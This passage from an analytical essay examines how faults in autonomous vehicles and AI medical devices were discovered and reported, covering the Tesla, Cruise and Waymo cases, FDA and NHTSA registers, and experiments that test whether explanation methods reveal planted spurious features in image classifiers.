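In the Key Largo case, the parties disputed whether the recording still existed. On 25 April 2019, a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Florida at about 60 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

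According to a *Washington Post* investigation in August 2025, the car sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla said it didn't have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered traces of the package from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyers called this an honest mistake. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead but had neither braked nor warned McGee.

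On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. The jury decided who was liable, not what went wrong in the system. The car kept its speed because McGee's foot was on the accelerator, but that does not settle whether a system meant mainly for highways should have been available on that road, or what it should have done when its driver stopped paying attention.

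The plaintiffs waited five years for data that the car had recorded and sent to Tesla. Without it, outsiders couldn't check Tesla's account of the crash. Whether the cause was carelessness or concealment, the delay had nothing to do with the complexity of Autopilot's networks.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

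Cruise's board hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to review the technical evidence. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the taxi had registered a collision but estimated the woman's position incorrectly, so it classed the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is sensible after a scrape with another car, but to stay where it was after a frontal collision. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, and the system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

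As in Tempe, the failure was fairly quick to diagnose because the modular record contained both the label "side impact" and the decision that followed from it. In November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed how the software responded to such collisions.

The regulators had a much harder time finding out what had happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The company's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls, also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits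 on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report. A fully interpretable driving system would have made no difference, because the officials who had to decide whether Cruise's other cars could stay on the road did not know what the car had done, even though Cruise knew within hours.

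### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

In Texas and Georgia, drivers usually have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. WBHM reported in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* that the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video in September 2025 of a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, driving around such a bus. The car stopped at first, but then crossed in front of the bus and drove down its other side while students were getting off.

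NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason and lists one known incident. NHTSA correctly thought it very likely that there had been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally. By 20 November 2025, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars.

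In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA in December, Waymo credited its field monitoring with finding the first known case, on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses and identified a cause. So the company may well have noticed the problem without help, but outsiders reported it publicly first.

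Two features combined to cause the fault. Waymo's cars are designed not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses, and this had caused no known trouble before. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. Neither feature looks dangerous by itself, so a reviewer could have approved both and missed the problem, much as a doctor could have approved every weight in the British liver score.

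The notice covers 3,067 cars. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo describes this as a change in priorities and does not mention correcting the predictions.

### The violations after the fix

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district replied that five more violations had followed, one while a student was still in the road, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. "Waymo's software updates are clearly not working as intended," the district's lawyer wrote. Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, however, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The last citation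 Waymo links to the fault dates from 14 November.

Later incidents are harder to dismiss. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March 2026.

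The immediate cause of the best-documented of these incidents differed from the one in the recall notice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car had behaved cautiously until the worker gave the wrong answer, but it's unclear why it needed to send the query.

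Some evidence points to other causes too. The district's videos date back to the first week of classes in August, several weeks before most cars received the release blamed for the failures, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The transport director said that some cars had not stopped at all, whereas the fault described in the recall notice affects cars that are already stopping or have stopped. Waymo first explained the Atlanta incident by saying that the car couldn't see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. In February 2026, Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that the company was collecting data on different patterns of bus lights (The Verge, 2026), which suggests that recognising the signals was still a concern.

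The diagnosis in the recall notice therefore probably did not fully explain why Waymo's cars pass school buses. It may still have correctly identified one fault, which the update may have fixed. Nobody outside Waymo can tell yet, because that would require the logs of the later incidents.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is surprising, since 19 of Austin's first 24 violations came before 20 November 2025. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents missing from the district's public count, or it is leaving out many of the early ones. NHTSA's total would help settle this, but its notice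 withholds the number as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the filing.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation; the first known case didn't, according to Waymo. The NTSB began a separate investigation in January 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

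### How often such failures occur

An investigation of one crash can establish its cause in great detail and still reveal almost nothing about how common the failure is. If a fleet has had one fatal crash, the usual 95% interval for the number expected over the same distance runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because investigators choose a case after someone has died, and nobody writes a comparable report on a fleet that has the same fault but has not had a fatal crash.

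Companies can use their own data to estimate how often a type of crash will happen. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a human on board. Even at the higher rate, Cruise would have had a 61% chance of covering that distance without such a crash. The fault was hard to find by waiting for a crash, but an engineer could have found it by simulating a person trapped under the car.

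Waymo's fault was much more frequent. Its fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 17 million miles between mid-September and 14 November 2025. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault in that period, which is one per 1.4 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile road test would have had about an even chance of producing no citations. Violations must have been more frequent than citations, because only some violations lead to one, but a release dated 20 August was probably tested largely while schools were closed.

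Judging whether the cars are worse than human drivers also requires knowing how often they meet a stopped school bus. Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars did better than human drivers around stopped buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the Austin district had counted 1.5 Waymo violations a week. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations by all drivers in a year, or about 195 a week over a school year of about 36 weeks, so Waymo's share is about 0.8%. If Waymo's cars make up 2% of the traffic that meets a stopped bus in Austin, they were already doing better than people before the update. If they make up 0.2%, they were committing violations about four times as often as people. Neither federal agency has published Waymo's share of that traffic.

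## Recall, complaint and injury registers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps public registers of injury reports and recalls for medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) keeps registers of crash reports and complaints about cars. A register with thousands of entries could show how soon faults tend to surface, but only if readers can tell which entries describe a fault in a model.

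### How a device report comes about

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million reports a year. It publishes them in the MAUDE database, without trade secrets or the names of those who reported.

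If a program gives a patient a 10% risk of sepsis and the patient falls ill, the FDA will receive a report only if someone, such as a doctor or the manufacturer, suspects that the program was at fault. But one in ten patients with that score should fall ill, so anyone looking at this case alone can reasonably conclude that nothing went wrong. In a similar example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device greatly overestimates the group's risk, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction. The American hospital scores had the same kind of fault, which the auditors found by comparing results across thousands of patients.

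Doctors may also ignore a program they find useless. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody then has a reason to file a report, even though the program has failed.

The reports that do arrive contain little about the software. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists entries for the lot number, the expiry date and whether someone reused a single-use device, but no dedicated entry for the software version, the inputs or the output. Reporters can describe these in the free text, but don't have to. The system dates from a time when medical devices were mostly physical objects such as stents and hip implants.

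### Blank fields and wrong categories

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to AI devices and counted the blank fields. These reports were less complete than reports on devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
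| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without dates and locations in the reports, it is hard to tell which version of the software was running or whether the reports come from one hospital or many.

Two products, a laboratory system that identifies bacteria and a home blood-glucose meter, account for 594 of the 943 reports. This may partly explain the blank fields, since people using a glucose meter at home are harder to follow up with than hospital staff. It also makes the figures weak evidence about programs that read X-rays or predict sepsis.

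Each report is classified as a malfunction, an injury or a death, but these categories are also unreliable. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose meter, and neither family indicated that the meter was involved. One report filed as an injury concerned a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Some of the meter's supposed malfunctions came from users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients remotely would have ranked near the bottom by number of reports because it had only two, but both were reports of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

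Even the total number of reports about AI devices is uncertain, because the database doesn't mark which devices use AI, so researchers have to match the reports to a separate list of AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 reports, concerning only 36 of the 691 devices it examined. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. The studies cover different years and devices, which probably explains most of the difference.

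Only 115 of the reports Reuters found, or 8%, mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. An unusually direct one, from June 2025, says that the algorithm in a prenatal ultrasound program attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 other reports said that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to the display of data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders can't check because the company holds both the recordings and the model.

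Some reports also arrive very late. A study in *The BMJ* examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports on all kinds of device from September 2019 to December 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6% missed the deadline, and over two thirds of those came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for active surveillance using data from routine care. Such surveillance would suit AI devices especially well because it would include patients for whom nobody filed a report.

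In March 2026 the FDA launched a new platform that it planned to use in place of MAUDE from May. The FDA promised to publish reports in real time and make them easier to search. This should help with delays on the FDA's side, but reports will still be incomplete when reporters leave fields blank.

### What recalls show about timing

Recalls are better evidence of a fault than injury reports, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. For software, a recall often means an update rather than the product's removal. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's authorisation,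 about double the share for all devices that took the same route to market.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the chance of a first recall using a method that allows for short follow-up. The chance was 3.4% in the first year, another 3.1 percentage points over the next two years, and 1.7 points over the two years after that. Recalls still seem to be concentrated soon after authorisation.

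*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. This median isn't the typical time a fault takes to surface, because it leaves out faults that nobody had found when the study ended in August 2024, and including them would lengthen it. It also includes the time between the company detecting a failure and the recall, which the register doesn't show.

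Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries for reports on 43 recalled devices. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of them. Some matches may have been missed because of differences in names, and some companies may have found the fault through their own tests. Either way, someone who watched only the public reports would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

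Both research teams also checked whether companies had tested the devices on patients or patient data before selling them. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on past data and 2.0 for devices tested in a prospective trial. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

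This is weaker evidence than it seems for London's view that testing matters more than understanding the model. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the programs sold on their own. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the estimated first-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. However, the adjustment may hide part of the effect of testing, because it also covered the kinds of problem reported for each device, and poor testing may lead to recalls by letting those problems through.

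It is also doubtful that most recalls concern a model. In the study by Lee and colleagues, manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from a neural network or from hardware, such as a badly calibrated sensor. Software companies can also fix a faulty model in a routine update without labelling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed such updates.

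Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure leads to rushed launches. A simpler explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more people can encounter each fault. The register can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't record how much each device is used.

### The TruDi navigation system

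The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, when the system had been on sale for about three years, its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. Before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and November 2025, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, in which at least ten patients were injured, according to Reuters. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both are suing.

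Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the injuries. It argues that the reports show only that a surgeon was using the system when something went wrong.

The number of reports rose from about 2.7 a year to about 25, roughly ninefold. But that number depends on three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported.

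If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and people became three times as likely to report a problem, the count would rise ninefold even if the system was as safe as before. Neither the amount of use nor the reporting rate is public. Use could easily have grown that much, since the earlier period included the product's launch and the first year of the pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations. Reporting may also have changed, because a lawsuit or a serious injury can make a company and its customers more careful about filing reports. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and it warns against using these reports to evaluate changes in event rates over time.

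It is also unclear whether the alleged errors involve the machine-learning part of the software. Acclarent said this part identifies anatomical structures and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. A navigation system has to track instruments with or without machine learning, so a wrong position could come from the older tracking system. The new software could also cause one, for instance by drawing the boundary of a structure in the wrong place. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them.

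A ninefold rise is a good reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that the AI caused the injuries. An investigator would need to know which version was running in each operation, whether the surgeon was using the new feature, and where the system showed the instruments. To compare the versions, the investigator would also need to know how many operations used each one. Some of this evidence may be in the court files, but a judge has restricted access to them. Four years of reports have therefore not shown whether the AI caused the injuries, and so far this has more to do with missing records and secrecy than with whether anyone can follow the model's computation.

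### Crash reports and the Tesla inquiries

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This avoids a weakness of the medical reporting system, which relies on someone first suspecting the software. The order covers both driverless cars and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

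In 2025 the government relaxed the reporting rule for Level 2 systems, mainly by dropping crashes in which a car needed towing but nobody was hurt. Companies still have to report a crash that sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) is therefore slightly too broad in describing the change as ending the duty to report incidents without deaths or injuries. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change as a way to make the industry more competitive, while critics said it would make malfunctions harder to spot. Because fewer crashes now have to be reported, a fall in reports after mid-2025 is not evidence of safer software.

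The same article says that Tesla accounted for over 800 of 1,040 reported crashes in one year. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove with these systems on, so the crash rates can't be compared from these reports alone. Tesla's rate would be a little over a third of the other companies' rate if its cars drove 90% of those miles, but more than three times as high if they drove half. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas a carmaker whose cars don't may never learn that its system was on during a crash.

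NHTSA's public crash files include the weather, the lighting and the type of road. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla has routinely done so. When these details are withheld, a reader can see that a car crashed in fog but cannot tell whether the fog contributed, or whether the car was running the same software as one that crashed the month before.

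NHTSA can see the withheld entries, and in October 2024 it used crash reports to open an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. It had identified four crashes in which sun glare, fog, dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. In the first, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The formal inquiry opened about eleven months later, and the pattern consisted of only four cases among hundreds of reports.

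In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into cars that had broken traffic laws while using the system, for instance by running red lights. It had 58 reports at the time, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports therefore described violations without a crash, which the crash-reporting order doesn't cover, so NHTSA needed other sources, such as drivers' complaints, to see the full pattern. Waymo's school-bus violations also came to public attention through video rather than crash reports.

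Neither inquiry began with a known cause. A camera blinded by glare, a network that misreads a traffic light and a planner that fails to act on a correct reading can all produce the same register entry. The driver's role adds further doubt because the driver, like the surgeon using TruDi, was supposed to be watching and could have stepped in.

### Comparing the two sectors

| | Medical devices | Driver assistance |
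|---|---|---|
| What prompts a report | Someone suspects the device | A serious enough crash soon after the system was on, or a driver's complaint |
| Amount of use | Not in the reports | Not in the reports |
| Software version | No dedicated entry | Required in crash reports, but often withheld from the public |
| Inputs | No dedicated entry | Weather, light and road, but no camera images |

The driving register probably produces a first signal sooner than the medical one, at least for crashes, because a car can record a crash by itself. The available figures can't confirm this. The 458 days for medical devices run from authorisation to recall, while the eleven months for Tesla run from a crash to an inquiry, and neither period starts when the fault entered the software. When a product changes every few weeks, its date of first sale is a poor guide to the age of a fault. *Regulatory insights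 from 27 years of artificial intelligence* finds that software changes also contribute substantially to recalls of AI medical devices, so the missing version number matters in both sectors.

If each register recorded the software version and the amount of use, analysts could calculate a failure rate for every release, and a sudden rise after an update would narrow the search for a cause. Companies could supply this information without revealing their models' weights. To find out why one release was worse, analysts would still need the inputs and outputs from individual cases, which usually only the company or an investigator with legal powers can get.

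## Experiments that plant a known fault and test whether explanations reveal it

When a heat map of a Covid-19 model highlighted a patient's shoulder, nobody could tell whether the map was right, because nobody knew what the model was using. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. They paste a tag onto every training X-ray of one class, train a network on the altered images, and check that it relies on the tag. Unlike a hospital with a failing model, they then know which pixels a correct explanation should highlight, and they can train a second network without the tag for comparison.

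### Three ways to explain a network

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. These maps tend to look speckled, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Integrated gradients starts from an all-black image, brightens it in steps until it matches the X-ray, and adds up the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the change in that pixel's brightness, so a pixel that is black in the X-ray always gets zero. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each layer as it calculates the gradient backwards through the network.

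Concept tests examine how a model responds to concepts a person can name. In the best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's internal activity, and the classifier's weights define a direction in that activity. TCAV then calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the score for a class.

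Influence functions rank training images by their effect on the result for a test image. For a training image z and a test image x, the formula is

influence(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the model's error on an image, ∇L describes how that error changes with the model's weights, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves. The result estimates how the error on x would change if z counted for more in training, without retraining the model. If the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray all have the same tag, the model may be relying on the tag.

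### A tag on children's hand X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds of explanation. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task they added either a small tag, stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, they added a tag reading "MGH" to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

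Training on tagged images doesn't guarantee that a network will use the tag, so the researchers measured how much it did:

spurious score = P(the model predicts class j after the tag is added, given that it predicted another class before).

If a model places 100 untagged X-rays in classes other than "pre-puberty" and adding the tag moves 90 of them into that class, its score is 0.90. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They therefore compared only models that depended almost completely on the signal with models that nearly ignored it.

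Next they compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
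- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image. A high value is bad, because someone who looks only at untagged images would get no hint of the fault.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model's map then looks like evidence of a fault that it doesn't have.

An invented example with four regions shows how these work. To keep the arithmetic simple, similarity here is the overlap between two maps, found by adding up the smaller of the two percentages in each region.

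| Share of the map's highlighting | Tag corner | Wrist | Fingers | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged image | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Normal model, tagged image | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Faulty model, untagged image | 5% | 45% | 40% | 10% |
| Normal model, untagged image | 5% | 50% | 35% | 10% |

The ideal map puts 100% on the tag, so the known-signal measure is 0.70. The cause-for-concern measure is 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.95, so the untagged images don't reveal the fault. The false-alarm measure is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.70. An engineer who worried whenever the tag lit up would correctly suspect the faulty model, but would also suspect the normal one by mistake.

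### What the explanations revealed

The actual results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
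| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

On tagged images, the faulty models' maps highlighted the tag, but the normal models' maps often did too. For the plain gradient, the normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal "tag only" map, not far below the faulty models' 0.65. On the dog pictures, the normal models' gradient maps were closer to the ideal than the faulty models' maps were (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag. When the signal was a blur, the maps failed even on images that contained it.

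Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern figures that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the four methods the similarity was below 0.4, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The faulty and normal models' maps of untagged hands evidently looked different. This difference may not come from the fault, since the maps of two normal models trained from different starting weights might differ just as much. Even if it does, an engineer would have only the faulty model's map, with no normal one to compare it with.

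When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripes, TCAV confirmed that the faulty models used them. It was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, but it failed to detect the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the faulty and normal models gave similar results, so someone who hadn't thought to test for tags would have missed the fault.

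Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the test image had a tag. But a common check on these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, improved in the faulty models. This makes sense because all the tagged training images came from one class. A user who relied on this check would have trusted the faulty model more than the normal one.

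So the explanations were useful mainly to people who already suspected a visible signal, and those people have a better test. They can calculate the spurious score by pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays and counting how many predictions change. If 90 change, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, well above a normal model's score of under 0.1. Bilodeau's team recommended the same kind of direct query on theoretical grounds.

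### What 200 people made of them

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge the dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Participants saw a model's predictions together with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training images or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings were:

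| | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV and knew about the signals rejected the faulty model. The paper describes the explanations as ineffective for uninformed users, which seems slightly too harsh. Uninformed users gave the faulty model a 4 without an explanation and a 3 with any of the three explanations, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model without putting them off the normal one. A rating of 3 might lead a careful hospital to investigate further, but a busy one would probably still use the model.

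But differences of one point may not mean much. People who knew about the signals but saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the normal one, for no obvious reason. The participants judged dog breeds, not X-rays, so the study can't show how radiologists would have done.

### A dispute about the measures

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores for heat maps, concepts and training images are in different units, so they can't be used to compare methods. They also found that the scores could miss complete failure. For a toy task of telling hearts from ovals, they created one set of perfect heat maps and another of pure noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, and the noise scored 0.965. The objection is serious, but it may depend on how researchers scale the maps before comparing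 them, since Adebayo's team measured a similarity of almost zero between two random images.

Cardozo's team replaced the similarity scores with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal network, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Their score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

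| Range over the three signals | Flat shapes | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

In the 3D scenes, the classifier was almost always right even when the image had no planted signal and came from an unaffected class. People could see nothing unusual in those heat maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown faults, and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

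But the fault was unknown only to an imagined human user, because the classifier had been trained on 70 networks with exactly that fault. A hospital couldn't assemble such a training set for a fault that nobody had discovered. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks with a square and see whether it recognises networks with a stripe. The two teams therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The maps may contain traces of the fault, but people can't see them, and a program can find them only after learning from examples.

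### An interpretable classifier for chest X-rays

Rudin's remedy is to build a model that shows its reasoning. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, using X-rays of people with and without an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction across the bottom of the image, each modelled on a real artefact. The added feature appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with an enlarged heart, and equally often in the test images.

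The AUROC rose with the share of enlarged-heart images that had the signal. It reached almost 1 when all of them had it, so anyone who judged the models by this test would have picked the worst one.

The researchers compared five post hoc methods, applied to an ordinary network, with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. For each disease, Attri-Net generates a map of the evidence in the image and makes its prediction by logistic regression on that map. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network. Strictly, it is only partly interpretable, because a neural network generates the maps. But its prediction depends on the map, whereas a post hoc heat map plays no part in the prediction it is meant to explain.

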